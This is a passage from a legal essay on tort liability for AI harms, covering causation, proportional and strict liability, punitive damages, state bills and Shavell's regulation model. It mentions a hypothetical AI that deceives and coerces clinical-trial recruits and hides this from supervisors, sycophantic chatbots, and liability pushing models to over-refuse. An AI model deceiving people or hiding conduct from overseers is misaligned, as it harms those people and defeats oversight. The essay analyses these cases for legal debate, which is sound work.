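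Market-share liability might work better for products that different firms build on one foundation model. If a user took similar advice from three such apps and could not say which had persuaded him, the apps would at least share much of their disposition. Deployers write their own instructions, add filters and sometimes train the model further, so a court would have to find that these changes made little difference to the behaviour that caused the harm. Even then, the developer of the shared model would be identifiable, so market shares would mainly help to divide damages among the deployers.

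Market-share liability also solves a different problem from the one the 1,400 users have. DES was linked to a cancer that young women otherwise almost never get, so the main uncertainty was which company had made the pills. The 1,400 users know which chatbot they used but not whether it hurt them.

### Proportional liability

Shavell's proposal to make damages proportional to the probability of causation, usually called proportional liability, directly addresses that uncertainty. Abraham notes that *Sindell* already measured damages this way, using market share as the probability. He adds that *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983) did something similar by allowing recovery for the reduction in a patient's chance of survival.

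In the chatbot example, each of the 1,400 plaintiffs would receive about 29 per cent of their $100,000 loss, or about $28,600. The payments would total $40 million, which is the amount of harm the model caused.

One objection to proportional liability is that almost everyone receives the wrong amount. Ben-Shahar describes Kaye's argument that courts should minimise the total of these errors, counting a dollar of overpayment the same as a dollar of underpayment. The ordinary rule is better by that measure because it underpays the 400 real victims by $40 million and overpays no one. Proportional liability underpays the victims by about $29 million and overpays the other 1,000 by the same amount, for a total error of about $57 million.

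Kaye's calculation leaves out deterrence, which is Shavell's reason for preferring proportional damages. Ben-Shahar reports that Levmore and Farber use the term "recurring misses" for a defendant's repeated escape from liability under the ordinary rule. Deterrence seems more important for an AI disposition with a relative risk below 2, because the defendant could escape liability this way across millions of users. But the objection remains serious for the individual victim, who gets less than a third of what he lost.

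Proportional liability also works fairly well despite Greenland's criticism. If the model really caused 800 injuries and prevented 400 others, each plaintiff receives half of what he should, but the developer still pays $40 million, the net harm, so its incentive to fix the model is about right.

There are also practical drawbacks. Ben-Shahar lists more lawsuits, more defendants in each, and the need to estimate an exact probability, whereas under the ordinary rule courts decide only whether it exceeds 50 per cent. Somebody would have to match injuries to versions of a model. For GPT-4o, that would mean finding the effects of an update that was in use for only a few days.

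Levmore worries that plaintiffs will look less hard for evidence if they can recover something without it. Ben-Shahar notes that the argument reverses if the defendant can more easily produce evidence, as a developer with stored conversations usually could. A developer would readily produce the conversations that cleared it, but courts would have to compel it to hand over the rest. Porat and Stein propose a more direct remedy, imposing liability on whoever created the uncertainty or had the best opportunity to prevent it. This remedy would fit the case of a developer that could cheaply have recorded which version each user had but did not.

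### Foreseeability and autonomous agents

Relaxed rules on factual causation will not help a plaintiff whose injury a court considers unforeseeable. This is a particular risk with autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital agent that wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated the specific sequence of decisions that led to the death.

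Abungu replies that the opacity and unpredictability of advanced AI result from developers' "abstraction choices" and are not inherent. In making these choices, developers put accuracy and efficiency ahead of being able to understand and predict the system. On this view, unpredictability that developers engineered should not excuse them from liability.

The proposal concentrates on duty because some states consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, and a judge can dismiss the case at that stage. Abungu would have these courts reason in broad categories and accept that agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would keep rules that already favour plaintiffs. They would still examine the particular facts when deciding breach and proximate cause, so that developers would not be liable for outlandish accidents.

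This would get more cases past the judge. However, the developer could make the same argument again at the proximate-cause stage, where Lior wants courts to describe the risk broadly. The premise about choice also seems overstated, since probably no one could now build an equally capable model that people fully understood. A better justification for Abungu's rule may be that the developer knew the model was unpredictable and released it anyway.

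### Plaintiffs who do not suspect the model

These rules apply only after someone has sued. In the cases that produced them, the plaintiffs had an obvious lapse to investigate, such as a doubled prescription or a pool without a lifeguard. A user whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may see no reason to consult a lawyer.

Suppose one in twenty of the 1,400 injured users, or 70 people, suspected the chatbot and sued. Even if all 70 won, the developer would pay only $2 million under proportional liability for $40 million of harm. More generous rules on proof would not lead the other 1,330 to sue. To make the developer pay for all the harm, a court would have to award each plaintiff about $570,000, nearly six times what any of them lost.

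## The case for strict liability and punitive damages

An award of nearly six times the plaintiff's loss would make the developer pay for harm to people who never sued. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would have courts go much further in some cases. He argues that companies training frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, impose risks on everyone else without bearing the cost. He would therefore make developers strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. If that harm came close to a disaster too large for any company to pay for, they would also owe punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim.

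### Frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

American law already imposes strict liability on a few activities that are dangerous no matter how carefully people do them. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil compares frontier AI development to two such activities, blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. Under the third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Weil thinks frontier AI development is clearly uncommon, because it takes enormous computing power, and sees the risk condition as the key issue. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson 2024) makes a similar proposal, relying on AI developers' admission that they do not know what their technology can do.

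Ramakrishnan sees serious obstacles in existing law. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things such as guns strictly liable under this rule, reasoning that the danger lies in buyers' misuse. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. A legislature could avoid both problems by declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous.

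In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil gives a further reason to prefer strict liability. He says negligence cases depend on whether the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution, but some AI failures will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so courts will have no missing precaution to identify. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour.

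The reply works for a model that is too dangerous to release. It works less well for a disposition like sycophancy, which may do a little harm to many people without making it wrong to sell the model. In that case, a negligence plaintiff does need to identify a precaution that the defendant failed to take, so Weil's argument may be stronger for mild dispositions than for the catastrophic ones he has in mind.

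### What drops out of the plaintiff's case

Proving that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury, which scholars sometimes call tortious-aspect causation, can take several steps. If a developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff has to show that the test would have revealed the behaviour, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that its response would have prevented the injury. If each step is independent and 75 per cent likely, the chance that all three hold is only 42 per cent. The second step looks especially doubtful for GPT-4o, because OpenAI heard that some expert testers were uneasy and launched it anyway.

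Under Weil's rule, the plaintiff only has to show that the model's behaviour caused the injury. He does not have to identify a defect, as he would in a products liability case.

Under strict liability, the man with epilepsy would no longer have to show what the earlier GPT-4o would have told him. But the court would still have to compare the reply he received with some alternative. He had already told ChatGPT that he planned to stop his medication. If the alternative is no reply at all, and there is a 60 per cent chance that he would have stopped anyway, he loses because there is only a 40 per cent chance that the reply made a difference. A negligence claim would at least let him compare it with a cautious reply that might have changed his mind. The court could make the same comparison under strict liability, but it would then be asking what the model ought to have said, which is close to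 asking whether the model was defective.

Strict liability does even less for the 1,400 injured users, of whom the new version hurt 400. It might widen the comparison slightly, by making the developer liable for injuries the old version caused as well. Suppose the old version caused 20 of the 100 injuries per million that occurred while it was in use. The chance that the chatbot caused a given injury would then rise from 29 to 43 per cent, which is still below 50 per cent, so all 1,400 suits would fail.

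The plaintiff must still notice an injury, identify the model responsible and prove that its behaviour caused the injury. He must also show proximate cause. In Weil's example, Meta releases a model that anyone can download, and Chinese laboratories learn from it and begin to catch up. OpenAI hurries in response, and its next system hurts someone. Weil accepts that no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for that injury.

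### Multiplying damages for harms that escape

Punitive damages can make a firm pay for harms that nobody traces to it. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the arithmetic in 1998. If victims trace only a fraction p of the harms a firm causes, the court should multiply the damages in the traced cases by 1/p. For a harm of h, the firm then pays h/p with probability p, so its expected payment equals the harm.

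| Share of harm traced | Total damages per dollar of loss | Punitive damages per dollar of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | $2 | $1 |
| 10 per cent | $10 | $9 |
| 5 per cent | $20 | $19 |
| 1 per cent | $100 | $99 |
| None | No multiplier works | No multiplier works |

The Supreme Court limited this formula's usefulness in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) by favouring single-digit ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. Such a ratio is enough if victims trace at least about a tenth of the harm. In the earlier two-failure example, the hidden failure caused $400 million of harm, of which victims recovered 1 per cent, or $4 million. A ratio of nine to one raises the developer's expected liability to $40 million. The developer then just breaks even on the $20 million fix that halves the failure. It would still refuse to pay $25 million for the same fix, which would avert $200 million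 of harm.

Where the formula works, it removes the reward for concealment. In the same example, victims recovered 80 per cent of the $100 million of traceable harm, and the developer could spend $5 million to cut that to 40 per cent. With a multiplier of 1.25 before the change and 2.5 after it, the developer would owe $100 million either way and would have wasted the $5 million. This works only if the court notices that tracing has become harder and raises the multiplier.

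The court also needs a separate multiplier for each failure. Together, the two failures do $500 million of harm, and victims recover $84 million. A court that knew only these totals would multiply every award by about six. The developer would then pay $500 million, which is the right total, but about $476 million of it would be for the traceable failure. Halving the hidden failure would save the developer only $12 million in damages and cost $20 million, so the developer would not do it. To set separate multipliers, the court would have to know how much of the harm from each failure went unnoticed, which is difficult to find out because nobody has a record of unnoticed harm.

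Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead. This requirement would give a more cautious party a say in deployment and make the developer pay for risk as soon as it deploys the system. However, insurers set premiums by the claims they expect to pay, so failures that produce no claims do not raise premiums.

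### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Once a possible disaster would cost more than a company and its insurers could pay, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets any worse. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases, so that companies pay for the expected liability before a disaster happens.

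Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants very ill, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would have done $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

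Damages also depend on tracing the harm to the system. If only half of such deployments led to a successful suit, the developer's expected payment would be $1 billion for $2 billion of expected harm, and the court would have to double the award to make up the difference. If the system hid its deception well enough that the participants blamed bad luck, they would not sue and there would be no award.

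Weil acknowledges that courts would resist. They normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. The ratio in his example is 200 to one. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, and he points out that some precedents support high multiples. But the limit on ratios seems harder to overcome because it is constitutional, so a legislature cannot remove it.

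The award would also depend on elasticity, the overlap between precautions against the smaller harm and precautions against the catastrophe. Weil would judge it by the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm. In the clinical trial, the developer might have paid someone to telephone every recruit. This would have caught the coercion but left the system just as willing to deceive people elsewhere, so the elasticity would be near zero. Or the developer might have retrained the system to deceive less in every task, and the elasticity could then be close to one. If the telephone calls were the more cost-effective precaution, the developer would owe little extra. This makes some sense, because a larger award would only have led the developer to pay for telephone calls. But it means the scheme does least to correct a dangerous disposition when a cheap superficial fix is available.

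A court could probably tell these two precautions apart, because experts could train copies of the system with and without the retraining and count how often each copy deceived people in other tasks. Turning the results into a sum of money would be much harder. Suppose the plaintiffs' expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and the elasticity at one, while the developer's expert puts them at 0.02 per cent and 0.1. If the court multiplies the expected harm by the elasticity, the first expert's figures give $2 billion and the second's give $20 million. The jury would have no past catastrophe to check either expert's figures against.

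Weil calls this a formidable challenge but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on the same kind of estimate. A jury would also know more than a regulator deciding in advance, because it would have seen how the system failed. This is a fair answer to people who think regulators would find the problem easier, but a regulator can often act on a ranking of precautions by usefulness, whereas a court has to set an amount of damages.

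### Ramakrishnan's replies

Ramakrishnan relies on judges' existing leniency about causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. Under strict liability, judges would no longer have carelessness to consider. He warns that they might still be lenient in such cases without admitting it, and speculates that they might instead examine causation more strictly and dismiss more cases against culpable developers. A plaintiff could reduce this danger by also suing for negligence, provided strict liability were added to existing law.

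Ramakrishnan's objection about evidence is more serious. A company that investigates whether its product hurts people may produce the proof of causation that its victims lack. He argues that finding such evidence costs the company more under strict liability.

Suppose a disposition has already done $100 million of harm, and victims can currently prove causation for 10 per cent of it. An internal study would raise that to 60 per cent. Under strict liability, the study would increase the developer's expected liability from $10 million to $60 million. Under negligence, suppose juries would find the developer careless half the time if it had not done the study, and a quarter of the time if it had. The study would then increase its expected liability from $5 million to $15 million. Both rules give the developer a reason to avoid the study, but the reason is stronger under strict liability, where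 the study adds $50 million to its expected liability rather than $10 million.

Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to how developers release models. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can log what customers do with it. If anyone can download the model, victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove that the attacker used it rather than another model. Because victims must prove causation under both negligence and strict liability, developers have an incentive under either rule to choose the riskier form of release. A developer facing a negligence suit has to weigh this incentive against the chance that a jury will find the release careless, but a strictly liable developer does not.

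Weil seems to claim the opposite. He says only strict liability encourages developers to look for new ways to reduce risk, because under negligence a developer that follows established safety practices has no legal reason to do more. Both claims can be true of different failures. Strict liability seems likely to improve the search for failures that victims will trace anyway, because the developer will have to pay for the harm and gains by finding the cause early. It could worsen the search for failures that victims will not trace without the developer's help, because the developer may gain by leaving the cause unexamined.

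Under existing law, a study can expose a company to punitive damages by showing that it knew about the risk. Weil's punitive damages would avoid this part of the problem because they would not require malice or recklessness. But Ramakrishnan expects that evidence of bad behaviour would still lead juries to award more for pain and suffering.

Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability gives a developer poor incentives when the possible harm exceeds its assets. He imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. A strictly liable company loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more dangerous release. Under negligence, it might choose the safer one, hoping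 a jury would find that it took reasonable care. This is a good argument against strict liability on its own, but it is less persuasive against Weil's full proposal, because a near miss from the more dangerous release should lead to punitive damages five times as large, if a near miss occurs and someone traces it.

Another objection is that liability could discourage developers from providing benefits they cannot charge for. Ramakrishnan considers a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse far too often. Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies and sees no reason to let developers impose risks on other people for free. But a general subsidy would not change the developer's choice about this question, as Ramakrishnan points out, and no legislature is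 likely to subsidise individual answers.

### What the bills require plaintiffs to prove

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), closely follows Weil's first proposal. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and denies developers the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot be expected to prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. Evidence about causation is often there too, but the bill covers only harm "caused by" a model and contains no presumption to help plaintiffs prove causation.

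The bill applies only when harm reaches a large total, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. A single event or many small harms over twelve months can reach these totals, so the bill could in principle cover a diffuse disposition. The disposition that caused 1,500 extra injuries would exceed the threshold, but the one that caused 400 would not. Group statistics could show that a model had seriously injured more than 500 people without identifying them. This might be enough for a state attorney general, who could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation. A private plaintiff would have to prove both the total and the cause of his own injury, so he would have to prove more about causation than in an ordinary negligence suit.

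Plaintiffs would have six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. This would help people with slow-developing diseases. On a literal reading, though, the six years would start when the man with epilepsy broke his hip, even if he did not suspect ChatGPT until much later.

The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and list factors that bear on whether a model is defective. Plaintiffs would therefore still have to prove a defect.

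The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make developers liable regardless of how careful they had been, and it sets no minimum amount of harm. It would cover only injuries "factually and proximately caused" by an AI system. The system's conduct would also have to be of a kind that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it, and it could not result from the intent or negligence of the user or of a firm that modified the system. The bill includes a presumption to help plaintiffs prove the equivalent of a human state of mind, but no similar presumption for causation.

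H 8052 could even make some harms harder to sue over. A developer would have an absolute defence, including against claims under existing law, if its model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same work. A reply that was only slightly too agreeable might well meet that standard. The developer could then escape a negligence claim even if it had carelessly released a model that gave such replies to millions of people. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), an earlier version, made this a defence to strict liability only, but that bill covered only injuries to people who were not using the system, so it would have excluded the man with epilepsy.

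In March 2026, Gilrein (2026) testified against HB 8052 for the technology trade group TechNet, telling legislators that strict liability usually applies to inherently dangerous activities and does not suit general-purpose technology. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) also opposed the bill. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 8052* (2026), lists the bill's last action as its referral to the House Judiciary Committee on 27 February.

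Illinois legislators are considering a bill that would instead limit liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A careless developer that had published both documents would owe nothing for such harms, even to victims who could prove causation.

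## The case for keeping the causation requirement strict

Shavell and Weil both look for ways to make a firm pay for harm that its victims cannot prove or never notice. Other writers think such harm mostly belongs outside tort law. Some object on moral grounds to making a developer pay someone it may never have hurt, and others expect looser proof requirements to make useful AI systems scarcer.

### Tort as a response to a wrong

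According to corrective justice theory, a person who wrongfully injures someone has a duty to repair the loss. Under civil recourse theory, the victim gains a power to demand redress from whoever wronged him, and may choose not to use it. On both theories, a lawsuit is between a particular wrongdoer and a particular victim. In Shavell's model, by contrast, damages are a price that makes firms take care, and it hardly matters who receives the money.

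Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, use civil recourse theory to explain why courts usually reject claims from people who face a higher risk of illness but are not yet ill. They argue that negligence law imposes a duty to take care not to injure people, not a duty to avoid creating risks, so a speeding driver who just misses a pedestrian owes the pedestrian nothing. They admit that standard deterrence theories have trouble explaining this rule, since the driver was as careless as one who hit somebody. Scheuerman (2012), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, also denies that risk alone is a harm, and concludes that neither utilitarian theories nor theories of justice support compensating people for it.

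On this view, someone who used GPT-4o in April 2025 and came to no harm has no claim, however careless the launch was. The 1,400 users with real injuries are a harder case, because the model caused only 400 of those injuries. Proportional liability would make the developer pay 1,000 people it never wronged. An economist can accept this to get the developer's total liability right, but a corrective justice theorist cannot, because paying those 1,000 people repairs no wrong.

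However, the argument supports requiring an injury much better than it supports any particular standard of proof. If the developer was careless, its model wrongfully harmed the other 400 users, yet none of them receives anything under the strict rule. A theory that requires wrongdoers to repair the losses they cause gives no obvious reason to prefer that result to 1,000 undeserved payments. Its defenders can reasonably reply that a court should not take anyone's money without adequate proof, but that principle does not settle how much proof is adequate when the defendant holds most of the evidence.

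In *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2020) reports another argument, that a machine which learns for itself breaks the link between wrongdoer and victim because the harm does not result from human agency. His examples suggest that this depends on how a court describes the risk. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate*, workers left a manhole open with lamps beside it, a lamp fell in, and an explosion burned a child. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing*, a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid, which exploded and burned an employee. The court defined the risk more narrowly, as splashing, and rejected his claim. If a court describes the risk broadly, as in *Hughes*, the link to OpenAI seems fairly strong, since its staff chose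 the training signals that made GPT-4o more agreeable.

American courts have also awarded damages for more than proven, completed injuries, including statistical losses in the DES cases and in cases about a patient's reduced chance of survival. Some also make defendants pay for medical monitoring, meaning regular tests for people they exposed to something dangerous. According to Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, a proposed part of the third *Restatement of Torts* would allow such claims without a present injury, which they regard as a break with tradition. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, challenge the harm requirement itself.

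Goldberg and Zipursky can accommodate medical monitoring by treating it as a court order to fund medical care before a tort is complete, rather than as damages. They say this explains why courts hesitate to give claimants a lump sum. A similar order might suit some AI dispositions. A court could require a developer to warn everyone who had discussed stopping a medicine with a faulty version of its model, without anyone having to prove that the model had hurt them, though someone would first have to discover the fault.

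### Benefits that nobody sues over

The economic argument for limiting liability is old. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbour's property, and New York's highest court refused to make the boiler's owners pay without proof of fault. The court reasoned, in a passage Stein quotes in *The Domain of Torts*, that society needs factories and machinery, and that the neighbour "receives his compensation for such damage by the general good". An English court took the opposite view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which Ramakrishnan cites. It said that if the owner of a dangerous machine cannot pay for the damage out of his profits, the public is better off without the machine.

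Ramakrishnan sides mostly with the New York court. He argues that strict liability makes a firm pay for all the harm it does but gives it no credit for benefits to people who never pay it. He expects this to matter especially for foundation models, because general-purpose technologies tend to produce many such benefits. In one example, a chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and the patient dies. A developer that had to pay for every such death might withdraw the feature even if it helped far more patients than it hurt. He also thinks liability could push developers out of the consumer market, where many users have mental health problems, and towards business customers.

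The imbalance is clearest in cases of suicide. Frances and Pierre (2026) report at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, involving ten people, seven of whom had died by suicide. Someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has nothing to sue over, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot contributes to 40 suicides a year and prevents 60, and that its conversations with distressed users earn the developer $120 million a year. The developer is strictly liable, and damages are $5 million for each death. A quarter of the 40 families win under ordinary rules of proof, and three quarters win under looser rules. Loosening the rules therefore raises the developer's annual damages from $50 million to $150 million, and the 60 prevented suicides do not reduce the amount in either case. Because the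 damages now exceed what the conversations earn, the developer will stop the chatbot from discussing distress at all, and 20 more people will die each year than under the ordinary rules.

The result changes if the developer can make the chatbot safer. Suppose a precaution costing $60 million would prevent 30 of the 40 suicides without affecting the 60 people the chatbot helps.

| Developer's choice | Suicides caused | Suicides prevented | Result under ordinary proof | Result under looser proof |
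|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chatbot unchanged | 40 | 60 | $70 million profit | $30 million loss |
| Add the precaution | 10 | 60 | $47.5 million profit | $22.5 million profit |
| Refuse all such conversations | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

The developer leaves the chatbot unchanged under the ordinary standard of proof but adds the precaution under a looser one, and 30 fewer people die. Loosening the standard therefore leads to 20 more deaths if the developer can avoid the harm only by giving up the benefit, but prevents 30 if it can avoid the harm and keep the benefit. Similarly, a surgeon who has saved 60 patients must still compensate one he carelessly injures, because saving the others did not require him to be careless with that one.

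A looser standard of proof would do worse if it let in many mistaken claims. If ten more families won even though the chatbot played no part in their relatives' deaths, the developer would owe another $50 million. It would then lose money even if it took the precaution, so it would refuse the conversations after all.

Most of this problem disappears under negligence. If no worthwhile precaution exists, the developer has not been careless and owes nothing, however easily families can prove causation. If the $60 million precaution exists, a developer that omits it is careless, because it would avert $150 million of harm. Looser proof of causation then makes the precaution worth buying for the developer, which owes nothing for the remaining deaths once it has done so. This assumes that juries judge carelessness accurately, which they will not always do. But this reasoning explains why Ramakrishnan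 can cite uncounted benefits against strict liability and still approve of courts that relax the proof of causation once a plaintiff has shown clear carelessness.

Some looser rules would even give the developer credit for the 60 suicides the chatbot prevents. If 1,000 of its users would otherwise have killed themselves, 980 now do, and the relative risk is 0.98. A court that set damages by group statistics would award nothing, because the chatbot reduces deaths overall. The families of the 40 people whose suicides it causes could win only with individual evidence such as transcripts. The difference in how courts treat harms and benefits is therefore greatest when they judge each death separately, as they ordinarily do.

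Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, disputes the premise that most of the benefits go uncounted. He says that developers and their customers largely capture the gains from more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. This is plausible for the catastrophes that concern him, since the victims of an engineered pandemic may never have used the model. It is less persuasive for a chatbot whose users receive both the help and the harm, and whose subscription price is far below the value of a life saved.

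### Liability without a known limit

Judges have also worried about where liability would stop. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified the balance sheet of a company that was in fact insolvent, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A chatbot's advice may reach far more people than a balance sheet, and its effects may last for years.

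More recent rulings show the same concern. Ramakrishnan cites *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which the California Supreme Court doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknowable hazards in every product that someone might use with theirs. He thinks foundation models would be even harder to insure, because developers cannot foresee most of their uses. He also cites *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) on when a court may reject a duty of care because of liability's effect on the community. There, the same court refused to make employers liable to the families of workers who caught Covid-19 on the job and took it home. The harm was foreseeable but widespread and hard to trace, much like the harm from a mild AI disposition.

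These cases support limiting who can sue more than they support demanding strict proof from those who can. *Ultramares* concerned a purely financial loss, whereas courts do not usually excuse a carmaker from paying injured pedestrians just because there are many of them. The class of potential plaintiffs is also less indeterminate for a chatbot than for a balance sheet that passes from hand to hand, at least when the developer keeps user accounts and records of use.

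Strict proof does not make liability very predictable either. In the example of ten million users, if plaintiffs have only group statistics, the developer owes nothing at 199 injuries per million users and $201 million at 201. An insurer would struggle to price that risk before launch because such a small difference in the injury rate could decide whether the developer owed anything.

### Dean Ball's objections

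Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has held fellowships at the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more practical case against governing AI through lawsuits. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he describes how American judges and scholars expanded product liability in the mid-twentieth century, hoping to make companies compete on safety. He calls the result a failure. Vaccine makers left the market, insurance for child daycare became very expensive, and towns removed diving boards from pools. He compares the system to a casino because most plaintiffs lost and a few won enormous sums.

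Much of Ball's complaint concerns causation. He doubts that juries can decide whether a vaccine or a chemical caused a disease when experts disagree. His main example is Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded Johnson $289 million, which later rulings cut to about $21 million. Ball says there is almost no evidence that such an exposure causes cancer, and he lists the World Health Organization (WHO) among the bodies that consider it unlikely. But the WHO's own cancer agency classed Roundup's active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015, so the jury had more basis for its verdict than he suggests.

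His worry is still serious for AI, because jurors would have to judge whether months of slightly warm replies changed a person's mind, and there is much less research on that than on weedkiller. Kevin Frazier's *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises the related concern that judges and state legislators lack the tools to manage AI risks consistently. But the casino is partly a product of all-or-nothing proof. If each of the 1,400 users received a share, there would be fewer jackpots but more claims.

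Ball would rather have AI companies and their business customers divide the risk by contract. AI systems would negotiate the terms, and the companies would receive a shield from tort claims. A reader of Hyperdimensional objected that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include payments to third parties, but the bystander would have no say in the amount. The objection is weaker for the man with epilepsy, who accepted OpenAI's terms. But he had no real chance to negotiate them, and no way to price the risk of a disposition that OpenAI itself had not measured.

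Ball softened his position somewhat after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, he calls the case "the tort system working as designed", though he stands by his earlier criticisms. He values tort law because it deals with harms that have already happened, and he points out that the European Union's AI Act and the best-known American state bills never mention sycophancy. The parents, however, have detailed transcripts, and their son's death is a harm nobody could overlook. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI disputes causation by pointing to his existing mental illness, but the court at least has evidence to examine. A family whose son had only become more isolated would probably never get to court.

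If tort law should not stretch to such cases, somebody still has to deal with the harm. Weil partly agrees. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says that lawsuits work well for concentrated harms such as car accidents, but a tax may suit pollution better because it would be impractical for everyone affected to sue. Ball's vaccine example supports the same point. Congress shielded vaccine makers from most lawsuits in the 1980s, but it also created a compensation fund. The fund presumes causation for listed injuries that appear within a set time after vaccination, which is a more generous rule on proof than the courts had offered.

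Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different exchange. Developers could choose to have private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government, check that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. These bodies could look for harmful dispositions without waiting for someone to be hurt and sue. But they would have to know what to look for, and according to Ball, the people who write rules for AI had not thought of sycophancy.

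## The case for regulation before harm occurs

Ball's private bodies would check AI models before anyone was hurt. A public regulator could do the same without offering developers protection from lawsuits in return. The economic case for combining such a regulator with liability dates back to Shavell's 1983 work.

### A minimum standard alongside liability

In Shavell's model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how that harm varies across firms. The regulator must therefore set one standard for all firms, and the best one is the level of care that suits a firm whose potential harm is average. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little. Under liability, firms adjust their care to their own risk, but they take too little if they might not be sued or might be unable to pay.

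When a firm faces both a regulatory standard and liability, it takes the level of care that the standard requires or the level that liability alone would induce, whichever is higher. The regulator can usually set a lower standard than it would without liability, because liability will lead the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

Shavell illustrates this with firms that could each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount in that range equally common. The best standard requires each firm to spend about $86 on care if there is no liability. When firms also face liability, the best standard depends on how likely victims are to sue and how much firms can pay.

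| Chance of suit | Each firm's assets | Best standard alongside liability | Firms whose care the standard raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | $80,000 | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| 65 per cent | $70,000 | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| 50 per cent | $60,000 | $86 | All of them |

In the last case, liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires, so it adds nothing.

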